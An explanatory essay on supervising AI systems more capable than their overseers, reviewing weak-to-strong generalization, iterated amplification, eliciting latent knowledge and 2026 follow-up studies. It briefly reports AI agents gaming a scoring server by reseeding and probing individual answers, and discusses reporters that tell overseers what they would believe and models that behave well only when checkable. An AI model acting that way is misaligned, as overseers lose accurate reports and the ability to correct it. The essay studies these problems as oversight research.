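# Where superhuman competence comes from under human oversight: latent pretrained knowledge or composed, checkable steps

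## What are the possible sources of competence beyond the supervisor's?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people judge what an AI system does and use those judgements to train, correct or stop it. This is simplest when the person can do the task at least as well as the system, as when a teacher marks a pupil's algebra. Once the system is better than the person, the person may fail to recognise a correct answer and may train it on mistaken judgements. Researchers have proposed several ways to supervise such a system, each of which depends on a view of where the system's extra competence comes from.

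Most of these systems are large language models, neural networks whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets the parameters in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. Nobody labels which sentences are true or which proofs are valid. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not readily follow instructions, as *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) notes of the base version of GPT-4. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a much smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose, such as questions paired with good answers.

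Reinforcement learning does not need example answers. The model makes an attempt, a reward function scores it, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, likens this to operant conditioning in psychology. If the scores come from human raters, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, a core part of how developers train assistants like ChatGPT. If a program can check the result, as with a sum or code that must pass tests, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

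The term "superhuman" makes more sense applied to a single task than to a whole system. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates performance per task and against adults who have the relevant skill, so a test of English writing counts only people fluent in English. Its top grade means outperforming 100% of humans. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the scale with its single-task examples, which include the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold and the chess engine Stockfish. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reserves "superintelligence" for a system that beats large groups of experts at virtually everything. Oversight becomes difficult well below either standard, once a system is better than its own supervisor at the task being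 supervised.

Suppose a supervisor wants to know whether a hard mathematical statement is true. She can check the proof of a single lemma, a small intermediate result on the way to a theorem. But the full argument has fifty lemmas, and she could not have found it herself or kept all of it in mind. A model labels the statement true, and its labels for such statements are correct far more often than her own judgments. How did the model become more accurate than she is?

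### Three places the skill might come from

The model may already have the skill by the end of pretraining. For example, tracking which claims follow from which should help a model predict mathematical text, so the base model may already encode something close to mathematical truth, even though its ordinary answers do not reliably show it. Such knowledge is called latent, and getting a model to use or report it without teaching it the content is called elicitation. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI relied on this idea in 2023 when they fine-tuned strong models on labels from weak ones. In their view, the weak supervisor need only "elicit what the strong model already knows".

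Here the supervisor contributes labels, marking a batch of statements true or false as best she can. She gets a fair number wrong and hopes the labels are still good enough to indicate which of the many things the model encodes she is asking about. But her labels fit more than one pattern. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a distinction from earlier work by Paul Christiano and others between a "direct translator", which reports what the model internally represents, and a "human simulator", which reports what a human judge would infer from limited evidence. The two give the same answer wherever the supervisor is right, so only her mistaken labels can separate them, and those favour the simulator.

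It is also unclear how a model would acquire superhuman knowledge from human text. Burns and colleagues admit that their experiments may be too easy, because the pretraining data contained many examples of human-level performance for the strong model to learn from. Knowledge beyond that level might be harder to elicit.

Christiano's own best-known proposal relies less on pretraining. It uses decomposition, which means splitting a task into smaller ones whose answers people can judge separately, then combining the answers. For example, a model that can handle single lemmas might handle a theorem if something combines them. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned decomposition into a training method called iterated amplification, in which a model learns from the answers that a person reaches with the help of several copies of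 it.

Under this account, the supervisor contributes structure. She asks which lemmas would settle the statement, judges the answers, and decides what they jointly establish. The standard for a good answer comes from how she coordinates the copies of the model, not from an outside measure. Her choice of lemmas therefore matters as much as her judgment of each one, because fifty correct lemmas do not prove the statement unless they jointly imply it. The trained model need not work lemma by lemma. Christiano and colleagues expect that it may learn to treat the problem as a whole and drop the structure that produced its training data.

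Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that a system has to discover new theorems and scientific breakthroughs by acting and observing the results, because existing human data by definition doesn't contain them. AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, is the classic case. Silver and Sutton's mathematical example is AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program from Google DeepMind that started from around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians. It then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system, which is software that accepts a proof only when every line follows from the rules.

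Here the supervisor supplies a proof checker and writes the statement in its formal language. The model then searches for both a proof and a disproof. She does not have to follow any of the lemmas, but she does have to make sure that the formal statement means what she intended, because the checker cannot verify that.

Silver and Sutton have both since started companies to pursue the idea. Kahn reports that Silver's Ineffable Intelligence, which is pursuing superintelligence through reinforcement learning, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026. Sutton has cofounded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

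Nothing stops one system from drawing on all three sources. AlphaProof itself began with human proofs.

### Source, signal and checkability

Three separate questions are easy to confuse: where an ability came from, what signal trained it, and whether a person can check the results. The source is a fact about the model's history. The signal is whatever data or scores were used to adjust the model's parameters. Checkability depends on the person and the task, so it can improve when the person gets a better tool, even if the model stays the same.

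Christiano and colleagues sort tasks by what can provide a training signal. For some tasks, such as winning a game of Go, a program can provide it. For others, a person can, by demonstrating the task or judging attempts. A third group is "beyond human scale", meaning that no single person can perform the task or take in enough of it to judge an agent's behaviour. Their examples include economic policy and the security of a large computer network. Ansh, writing on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, instead sorts tasks into those people can perform, those they can evaluate but not perform, and those they can neither perform nor evaluate. He warns that this is not a ranking by difficulty. Designing secure cryptographic protocols may be as hard as AI safety research, and people may be better at judging the cryptography only because more work has gone into it.

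Suppose that reinforcement learning against a proof checker has improved the model in the example. We then know that the training signal was a program's verdict, but not where the new competence came from. Training may have made common the proofs that the base model could already write one time in a thousand, it may have rewarded new arrangements of familiar lemmas, or the model may have found a technique that no text contains. We also know little about whether the supervisor can check the output. A proof that runs to ten thousand formal lines can be certain but unreadable. The same model may also later give verdicts in plain English on statements that nobody has formalised, which the proof checker cannot check.

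The camps disagree most sharply about how far the training signal limits performance. Silver and Sutton argue that rewards based on human "prejudgement", where a rater scores an action without seeing its consequences, usually put an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the agent cannot discover strategies that the rater undervalues. Burns and colleagues found that strong models consistently outperformed the weak models that labelled their training data. I think these claims conflict less than they seem to. Flawed labels could bring out an ability the model already has but fail to create one it lacks, in which case performance would be limited by what the model encodes.

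### What each account predicts

The accounts differ in what they lead one to expect before and after training.

| Account | Examples needed | Heavy sampling before training | Where no person can check the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent knowledge | Few, since labels only indicate an ability | Complete correct solutions already turn up occasionally | Little loss, if the model encodes the concept |
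| Decomposition | Enough to teach splitting and combining | Single steps often succeed, complete solutions almost never | Errors build up and gains stall |
| Search | Few from people, but a vast number of attempts | Some solutions stay out of reach at any affordable number of samples | No loss while an external signal remains |

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, give the first column a mathematical form. Their measure adds up, over the training examples, how much worse the model predicts each label before training on it than the finished model predicts new labels:

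EDL = Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − L)

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on example i when it first sees that example, and L is the finished model's average loss on fresh examples. Suppose the model in the example starts at chance, a loss of 1 bit per true-or-false label, and ends at 0.2 bits. If its loss stays at 1 bit for 20 labels and then drops to 0.2, the total is 20 × 0.8, or 16 bits. If its loss falls in a straight line over 20,000 labels, the total is about 8,000 bits. We would expect a small total from elicitation, while a large one suggests teaching. Counting examples alone is less reliable, because Donoway and colleagues also show that a single example can remove many bits of uncertainty about an underlying rule.

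Some evidence suggests that eliciting latent capabilities can take little training. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the performance gap under study. Christiano and colleagues trained models to decompose problems using tens of thousands of worked decompositions, on tasks where ordinary supervised learning took tens of millions of labelled examples. But those were toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and a hand-written program split them, so it remains open whether a person could split real mathematics problems.

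The usual measure for the sampling column is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts solves a problem. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is one in a hundred, 500 attempts will include a success more than 99% of the time, but if p is one in a million, they will do so only about 0.05% of the time. The supervisor must ask for a proof rather than a verdict, because a model that guesses "true" or "false" at random will soon give the right answer.

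If a proof decomposes into fifty lemmas and the model gets each one right 70% of the time, independently, it produces a complete correct proof about once in 56 million attempts. If a reliable checker rejects each wrong lemma and the model tries again, it needs about 71 lemma attempts on average. The model therefore has the skill for every step but almost no full-solution support (a realistic chance of producing a complete correct solution within a feasible number of samples).

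*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) cites earlier findings that pretrained models can match or beat their further-trained versions on pass@k when k is large, even when that further training used verifiable rewards. This favours latent ability, at least on the problems tested. If a pretrained model failed even with many samples, that would be less clear evidence against latent ability, because a model might encode whether a statement is true while being unable to write out a proof. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* points to studies that recovered truth-related information from a model's internal activity without labels.

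Performance on uncheckable steps matters most to the supervisor and is the hardest of the three to measure, because measuring it requires someone who knows the right answers. Researchers usually get round this with a method called sandwiching, in which they choose a subject where the answers are known, withhold them from the supervisor, and see how well she and the model do without them. Ansh favours running such tests on subjects that resemble the ones people cannot judge. He adds that a model trying to deceive its overseers could probably tell the two kinds of subject apart and behave well only on the kind where people know the answers.

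## What does weak-to-strong training assume the strong model already knows?

Sandwiching requires a supervisor that is less capable than the model, but the supervisor doesn't have to be a person. In their 2023 experiments, Burns and colleagues used a small language model as the supervisor, having it label training data for a much larger one. The experimenters had the correct answers, so they could measure how far the large model outperformed its supervisor. All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and their pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude.

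Weak-to-strong training fine-tunes a more capable model on labels from a less capable supervisor, in the hope that the model will surpass the supervisor. This hope depends on what the strong model learned in pretraining. Burns and colleagues argue that a model that can write complicated code should also encode whether that code follows the user's instructions. The labels then only have to indicate that the task is to judge whether the code follows instructions, and not, say, its length or style.

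Fine-tuning rewards the student for matching its labels even when they are wrong, so a capable student might learn to imitate a poor supervisor very closely.

### The procedure and the performance gap

For the language tasks, the team split each dataset in half. They fine-tuned the small model on one half with correct labels, then used it as the weak supervisor to label the other half. They fine-tuned the large model on these predicted labels and tested it on fresh examples. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels. They call this copy's accuracy the "strong ceiling" and use it to represent everything the large model knows about the task.

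The performance gap recovered (PGR) compares the three results:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 80%. The student has gained 15 of a possible 20 points, so the PGR is 0.75. The PGR would be 0 if the student copied its supervisor perfectly and 1 if it matched the ceiling.

The ceiling may overstate latent knowledge, because fine-tuning on correct labels can teach a model new things as well as elicit what it already encodes. On seven of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues also tried putting five correctly labelled examples in the prompt, without changing the model's parameters. For the largest models, this performed nearly as well as fine-tuning on many of the tasks, which suggests that most of the relevant knowledge was already there. Researchers could not calculate a PGR for a truly superhuman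 task, because nobody would have the correct labels.

### Language tasks, chess puzzles and human preferences

The language tasks came from 22 standard datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and tweet sentiment, all converted into yes-or-no questions. When GPT-4 learned from labels produced by a model at about GPT-2's level, it typically recovered around half of the gap. Larger students also recovered a larger fraction. This fits the latent-knowledge account, since a better pretrained model should encode the concept more clearly.

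The effect also appears outside OpenAI's private models. The research group EleutherAI repeated the experiment with two openly available models, using Qwen1.5 with half a billion parameters to supervise Llama 3 with eight billion. Llama 3 beat Qwen1.5 on all 21 datasets where there was a gap to recover.

Weak-to-strong training worked less well on chess puzzles, where the models had to find the best first move. Their pretraining data had included games between players rated 1800 or higher, roughly strong club players. The PGR could exceed 40% when the supervisor was only somewhat smaller than the student, but it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. For any given supervisor, it fell as the student got larger. Some students did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. In those cases the weak labels suppressed a skill the model already had, so latent knowledge is not enough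 unless the labels are good enough to bring it out.

Burns and colleagues got better results by crossing the gap in stages, a technique called bootstrapping. The smallest model labelled puzzles for a slightly larger one, which labelled new puzzles for the next, with two intermediate sizes before the final student. Accuracy then kept rising with student size where it had flattened out before. People might likewise supervise a slightly superhuman model, which would then supervise a better one. But bootstrapping helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on the third kind of task, where the smaller steps were no easier than the large one.

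That third task was reward modelling, which means predicting which of several chatbot replies a human rater preferred. It is the task closest to real oversight, because developers use such predictions as the score in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Weak supervision did worst on this task, with students usually recovering about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

One remedy was to fine-tune the student first on the text of the conversations, without the preferences. This raised the PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even when measured against a ceiling model that had received the same fine-tuning. Burns and colleagues suggest that the extra text made the task more "salient", meaning more prominent among the things the model represents. They also concede that people or stronger models may have written some of the replies, so the text itself could have carried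 useful information.

### The confidence loss

The largest improvement on the language tasks came from a change to the loss, which is the quantity that training tries to reduce:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂_t(x))

Here f(x) is the student's estimated probability that the answer to question x is "yes", and f_w(x) is the supervisor's. CE, or cross-entropy, is a penalty for departing from a target. The term f̂_t(x) is the student's prediction rounded to 1 if it is above a threshold t and to 0 otherwise. So the first part of the formula pulls the student towards the supervisor's label, and the second pulls it towards a more confident version of its own prediction. The weight α sets the balance between the two.

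This amounts to training the student on a weighted average of its own answer and the supervisor's. Suppose the right answer is "yes", the supervisor gives it a probability of 0.3, and the student gives it 0.9, which is rounded to 1. If α, the weight on the student's answer, is 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. The student keeps its correct answer, whereas ordinary fine-tuning would have pulled its probability towards 0.3.

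The same arithmetic does harm when the supervisor is right and the student is wrong. If the supervisor correctly outputs 0.7 and the student outputs 0.1, the target is 0.175, which overrides the correct label. The added term brings in no information from outside the student, so it can help only if the student is right more often than the supervisor when they disagree. This is why the method presupposes latent knowledge.

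The training details also reflect this assumption. Burns and colleagues started α at zero and raised it over the first fifth of training, so the supervisor's labels had the most influence at the start. They set the threshold so that half of each batch counted as "yes", which suited datasets they had balanced themselves. A supervisor facing an unfamiliar task might not know the right proportion.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning. EleutherAI found only weak evidence of a benefit with its own pair of models. The confidence loss improved results on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant. The original results also suggest little effect for models in that size range.

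### Learning the supervisor's mistakes

With unlimited data, a student that fits its labels perfectly would reproduce the supervisor and have a PGR of zero. Burns and colleagues saw early signs of this when the supervisor was much weaker than the student. The student's true accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training set. Stopping at the peak would have improved the PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks and about 5 on reward modelling, but finding the peak this way requires the correct answers, which a real supervisor would not have.

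EleutherAI frames weak-to-strong training in terms of prior probability. The labels are better evidence of the supervisor's habits than of the truth, but pretraining gives the student a strong initial bias towards the truth. Suppose one rule predicts every answer the supervisor gives, while another predicts the truth and assigns a one-in-five chance to the supervisor being wrong. Ten labels with two errors favour the imitating rule by 1/(0.8⁸ × 0.2²), or about 150 to 1. Every further batch like this multiplies the odds by about 150 again, so the bias from pretraining has to be very strong, or training has to stop early.

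How much the student improves on its supervisor depends heavily on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. If errors fall at random, the student cannot predict them and tends to learn the underlying pattern instead. When Burns and colleagues flipped labels at random, the student became far more accurate than the labels. When they built a supervisor whose errors the student could easily reproduce, the student barely improved on it. Human mistakes are unlikely to be random. For example, people misjudge long proofs more often than short ones, and a model could learn this tendency.

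The random-error result is also a reason to doubt that a positive PGR shows latent knowledge, since a student can beat noisy labels just by averaging out the noise. Theorists have proposed other explanations for how a student outperforms its teacher, which *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) sorts into greater capacity in the student, different regularisation (constraints that discourage an overly close fit to the data), and stopping before the student has absorbed the teacher's errors. The paper examines whether a student with none of these advantages could still outperform its teacher in linear regression, where there is no pretrained knowledge of language to elicit.

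Other findings support the latent-knowledge interpretation more directly. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, despite having more capacity to do so. Burns and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. A probe trained with correct labels on the original strong model averaged 72% accuracy. After they fine-tuned the model on weak labels, a new probe reached 78%, compared with 82% for a model fine-tuned on correct labels. Fine-tuning on the flawed labels had apparently made the right answer easier to read from the activations.

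### Reporting the truth or predicting the supervisor

Human supervisors face a harder version of the imitation problem, which *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) described two years before the weak-to-strong experiments. In its example, a model predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras. The predictor may encode the tampering, because that helps it predict the footage, while the people watching see nothing wrong.

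Suppose the camera watches a diamond on a pedestal. To find out what the predictor encodes, one could train a second component, called a reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions. The training examples would be cases where people know whether the diamond is still there. A direct translator would do well on these examples. A human simulator would too, which *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes as translating the observations correctly and then filling in the rest by human reasoning.

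The two reporters disagree when someone steals the diamond and feeds the camera a convincing fake. The honest one reports that the diamond is gone, and the simulator reports that it is still there. But people cannot label this case correctly, because the footage looks the same to them. If they leave such cases out of the training data, both reporters fit the data perfectly and, as Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* points out, training does not favour the honest one. If they include such cases, their wrong labels will penalise the honest reporter.

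In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, which wrote the original report, held a contest for ways to tell the reporters apart and received 197 proposals. Several entrants noticed that an honest reporter's answers should change between the real vault and the faked one, while the simulator's would not, so they suggested rewarding answers that vary. *ELK prize results* explains how this fails. A reporter could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any story consistent with the footage, so its answers would vary without following the truth.

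Another proposal was to penalise abrupt changes of answer. In a series of robberies, a thief might put up a screen in front of the camera faster each time. The simulator reports every theft until the screen goes up too quickly for the camera to record, and then it reports that the diamond is safe. An honest reporter would not change its answer abruptly in this way. However, the predictor might store what it knows about the world as sentences, in which case adding the word "not" would be a tiny internal change that greatly altered the facts represented. The honest reporter's answers could then seem to change more abruptly than the simulator's.

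These counterexamples show that a method could fail, but not how often it would. Many rest on the assumption that simulating a human is simpler and faster than translating honestly. For one family of proposals, the Alignment Research Center expects that a real system would translate in some places and imitate people in others. The positive PGRs of Burns and colleagues show that students trained on flawed labels do not always learn pure imitation. To study the problem experimentally, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) introduced 12 datasets and a set of models fine-tuned to make systematic errors. Researchers can use them to test whether the correct answer can still be read from a model's activations when its output is wrong.

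### Two differences from human oversight

Burns and colleagues identify two ways in which their experiments may make the problem look too easy. They call the first "imitation saliency". Their student models had not been pretrained to predict the errors of small language models, but a future model trained on human writing will probably be very good at predicting what people say. It could therefore learn to imitate its human supervisors much more easily than the students could learn to imitate their weak supervisors.

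"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" tested an extreme case by adding a sentence to every prompt that gave the supervisor's opinion and asked for the model's own, so the model could copy the supervisor just by reading the prompt. The average PGR dropped from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary fine-tuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. The models presumably knew as much as before, but they had found an easier way to match the labels.

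The other difference is "pretraining leakage", which means that the pretraining data contains human-level answers. GPT-4 could surpass a GPT-2-level supervisor partly because people more capable than GPT-2 had written much of GPT-4's pretraining data, which probably included simple science questions very close to those in the tests. No such text exists for a model that surpasses all people, so its superhuman knowledge would have to come from patterns that no author had put into words, or from reinforcement learning.

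Burns and colleagues tried once to remove the leakage, in an experiment with images. The supervisor was AlexNet, an older image classifier with 56.6% accuracy. The students were linear probes on two versions of DINO, a vision model trained on images without category labels.

| Student | Accuracy with AlexNet's labels | Accuracy with correct labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
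| DINO ViT-B/8 | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

Both students beat AlexNet, so a model does not need to have seen a task's labels in pretraining for weak supervision to work. (PGR can be misleading, though. In the table, the second student gained almost twice as many points as the first but has a lower PGR.) But people invented the categories and can recognise them at a glance, so the experiment provides little evidence about concepts that no person has. Repeating weak-to-strong training on models saved partway through pretraining would test the leakage more directly.

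Burns and colleagues also fine-tuned models on easy chess puzzles with entirely correct labels, then tested them on hard ones. The models did no better on the hard puzzles than they had without fine-tuning, and sometimes did slightly worse. Training on human labels may likewise fail to improve performance on hard cases if people can reliably label only the easy ones.

Burns and colleagues set out further assumptions behind the plan to use the method on superhuman models. A concept such as honesty must be natural to the model, so that weak labels can pick it out, and the base model must not already be deceiving its trainers. The gap between supervisor and student may also have to stay moderate, perhaps within four orders of magnitude of effective compute.

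### Reinforcement learning and the results of 2026

Later researchers have extended weak supervision from yes-or-no labels to reasoning, and some have combined it with debate between models. *SwS* (2025) generated new mathematics problems in areas where a model was weak and used answers from a generally less capable model. The stronger model still improved after reinforcement learning on these problems and answers. The gain depended on a filter that discarded problems where the two models consistently disagreed. The filter makes sense as engineering, but it removes many of the cases in which the stronger model would have to overrule a mistaken supervisor.

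*Critique-GRPO* (2025) had a weaker model rewrite a stronger one's solutions, then trained the stronger model on the rewrites. The stronger model's average first-attempt success rate rose by 12.3 percentage points to 65.55%, compared with 63.75% for a standard reinforcement learning method. However, the weaker model worked from critiques that contained the correct answers, so its supervision was not limited to what it could work out itself.

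In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 try to improve the training method. The supervisor was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was one with four billion. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on predicting which chatbot reply people prefer. The agents reached 0.97 after five days.

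That score needs some discounting because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that compared them with the correct answers. Some exploited this by trying many random starting points and keeping the luckiest, or by changing individual answers to see whether the score went up. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the researchers detected and disqualified such entries. Even so, the correct answers guided the search for a method, and a person supervising a superhuman model would not have those answers.

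The transfer tests are more informative. According to Anthropic, the best method achieved a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code. The second-best achieved 0.75 on mathematics, but its PGR on code was negative. Wen and colleagues attribute that failure to the method's reliance on the student's judgements from before training, which were much worse for code.

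Several of the agents' methods also depend on what the student already knows. One, which scored 0.93, searches the student's activations, without using any labels, for a direction that consistently separates the options. The weak labels then help determine which end of that direction means "better". Another, which scored 0.78, measures how strongly the untrained student prefers one reply to the other across several wordings of the question. It also estimates how often the supervisor errs on different kinds of example, then uses Bayes' rule to combine the student's preference with the supervisor's label. Where the supervisor looks unreliable, the student's preference decides the final label.

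Wen and colleagues tried this second method on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, using Anthropic's production training system. Performance rose by 0.5 points, which was within random variation. Anthropic's summary describes the method as the agents' most effective, but the full report shows that other methods had scored higher on the small models. The trial may therefore understate what the agents had found.

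The immediate cause of the failure was that the base model's preferences between the replies were too weak to correct the supervisor's labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that the model had the knowledge but that their way of eliciting it was poor. They made the model choose between A and B in a single token (roughly a word) and did not try letting it reason first.

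## Does weak supervision fail when pretraining has not supplied the concept?

A single trial on a finished model, such as the one on Claude Sonnet 4, cannot show whether the model lacked the knowledge or the researchers failed to elicit it. Repeating weak-to-strong training on many pretraining checkpoints of the same model is more informative, because the early checkpoints have had little chance to learn the concept.

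Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, did this with published checkpoints from two models. Checkpoints are copies of a model's parameters saved partway through training. They used 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, supervised by one-billion-parameter models. The task was reward modelling, with one dataset about helpfulness and one about harmlessness.

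Students built from the earliest checkpoints (roughly the first 15 for Pythia) failed to beat their supervisors. As pretraining continued, student accuracy rose past the supervisor's, then levelled off and fluctuated randomly.

This is what the latent-knowledge account predicts, but an early checkpoint lacks much more than one concept. Pythia's checkpoints are closer together at the start of training, so the first 15 cover only about 3% of pretraining. The experiment shows that weak labels cannot make up for a general lack of pretraining, but it doesn't test a well-trained model that is missing one particular concept. Researchers could test that by removing all text about the concept from the pretraining data.

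### Can a probe find the concept?

To look for a more specific link, Yao and colleagues trained linear probes on the checkpoints. They relied on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that language models encode high-level concepts as directions in activation space. If "more helpful" is encoded this way, a linear probe trained on correct labels should find it.

The table shows how closely the accuracy of weakly supervised students followed evaluation loss and the probe's accuracy over the first 50 checkpoints. Evaluation loss is a general measure of how well the model predicts text. R² is the share of the variation in student accuracy that a straight-line relationship with each measure accounts for.

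| Model and dataset | R² with probe accuracy | R² with evaluation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 |

The probe predicted student accuracy better in three of the four settings, so general progress in pretraining is probably not the whole explanation. (Rank correlations also favour the probe in three settings, but there the exception is OLMo on harmlessness.)

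However, the design of the experiment guaranteed some of this correlation. Yao and colleagues froze the model's parameters and trained only a linear layer on top. The student was therefore a linear classifier on the model's activations, like the probe, and differed mainly in whose labels it learned from. Freezing the parameters also prevented the model's representations from changing, whereas Burns and colleagues got better results by fine-tuning all the parameters. The evidence covers only reward modelling in models with about seven billion parameters, not mathematics or code.

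Yao and colleagues suggest that probes could show whether weak supervision is likely to work before the full training run. But a probe needs correct labels, which the supervisor of a superhuman model lacks. A probe may also succeed by detecting something correlated with the concept, such as the length of a reply. It may fail even though the model represents the concept, because the representation is more complicated than a single direction.

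### A warm start and an error floor

Yao and colleagues also give a mathematical account of why pretraining matters. They represent the concept as a target direction in a d-dimensional space. The student is another direction, which training gradually turns, and the supervisor is a fixed direction partly aligned with the target.

A random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to any given target. In d dimensions, their correlation is typically around 1/√d, or 0.01 when d is 10,000. Yao and colleagues consider only "hard" concepts, which have no simple linear or quadratic trend for training to follow. They adapt an earlier theorem to show that a student with a random start learns almost nothing about such a concept when the number of examples grows in proportion to d. This holds even if every label is correct, so a better supervisor would not help.

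In their model, pretraining provides a warm start by finding the direction along which unlabelled data varies most. If that direction is close enough to the target, the student begins in a region where training pulls it towards the truth despite the supervisor's bias. Leaving out a term that vanishes as d grows, its expected squared distance from the target after T steps, D_T, satisfies:

D_T ≤ rᵀ · D₀ + (1 − rᵀ) · D_∞, where D_∞ = 7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²

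D₀ is the squared distance at the edge of the region, and r is slightly below 1, so the first term fades as training continues. D_∞ is the error floor, which depends on the step size δ, the noise G in each update, the strength μ of the pull towards the target, and the supervisor's bias φ. Smaller steps shrink the first part of the floor, but only a less biased supervisor shrinks the second part, and halving φ cuts it to a quarter.

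The formula limits the student's error but doesn't guarantee that the error is lower than the supervisor's. For it to be lower, the supervisor must also be further from the target than the student's floor. Yao and colleagues consider this likely because a small model makes systematic errors.

In their simulations, a student that started with a correlation of 0.1 never overtook the supervisor, while students that started at 0.7 or above did so quickly. Very long training then pulled the successful students back towards the supervisor's mistakes. In a separate simulation with a well-chosen step size, a student that started out worse than its supervisor eventually overtook it. So a warm start only requires the student to begin close enough to the target for the labels to steer it, even if it is not yet competent. In simulation, students could start up to about 50 degrees from the target, compared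 with the 0.6 to 6.1 degrees that the theory guarantees in three worked examples.

### Locating a feature within a known subspace

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) assumes a different starting point for the student. The student starts with a subspace, a smaller set of dimensions, that contains the target direction, but without even an approximate estimate of the direction itself. Suppose a base model uses 128 of its 1,024 dimensions for features of mathematical writing, such as whether a claim is rigorous, widely believed or true. Training on the supervisor's labels then only has to find the direction for truth within those 128 dimensions.

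In this setting, the true reward is a sum of contributions from several tasks, each of which depends on one direction. The weak model specialises in one task and is already closely aligned with that task's direction. The student generates inputs that lie almost entirely in the relevant subspace, the weak model scores them, and the student adjusts its parameters after each score.

Awano and Suzuki prove that the student finds the direction after roughly s^(3/2) scored inputs, where s is the number of dimensions in the subspace, regardless of the size of the full space. Doubling s multiplies the number of inputs needed by about 2.8. In this model, pretraining can therefore supply a concept to varying degrees, and the student needs more scored inputs when pretraining supplies less.

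They compare this with standard fine-tuning on accurate labels for inputs spread evenly over the whole space. In a simulation with 1,024 dimensions and a 128-dimensional subspace, the parts of the weakly supervised student that began with enough alignment reached an alignment of about 0.95 within 10,000 steps. Standard fine-tuning had not converged after 20 million steps. It also overwrote features that the student needed for a related task, while weak-to-strong training preserved them. The advantage comes from the student's choice of inputs and a mathematical transformation of the scores, not from the weak labels themselves.

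In this work, the student "surpasses" its supervisor by gaining the target feature while keeping other abilities that the specialised weak model never had. Its alignment error still cannot fall below a floor that includes the weak model's own error. The theorem therefore explains how labels can bring out a half-known feature, but not how a student becomes more accurate than its supervisor on the supervisor's own task, which is what the person judging the fifty-lemma proof needs.

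### Knowledge that comes from the supervisor

Both theories assume that the student already has most of what the labels point to. But supervisors may know things that their students do not. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the contributions of the student's existing knowledge and the supervisor's knowledge, using 12 pairs of models and 15 of the language tasks from the original weak-to-strong experiments. For each pair, they trained a ceiling model, another copy of the student fine-tuned on correct labels. They then sorted the test questions by whether the ceiling model and the supervisor each answered them correctly.

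The weakly supervised student scored 71.9% on questions that the supervisor got wrong and the copy got right. Goel and colleagues attribute these correct answers to elicitation, since the supervisor could not have supplied them. The student scored 42.2% on questions that the supervisor got right and the copy got wrong, and they attribute those correct answers to "complementary knowledge" from the supervisor.

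These figures are accuracies within two groups of questions that differ greatly in size, not shares of the improvement. The averages Goel and colleagues report imply that the copy alone was right on about 10% of all questions, and the supervisor alone on about 3%. Elicitation would then account for about seven correct answers in every hundred questions, and complementary knowledge for about one. The estimate for complementary knowledge may still be too high, because with yes-or-no questions, a second copy trained on correct labels from a different random start would probably also get some of the first copy's mistakes right.

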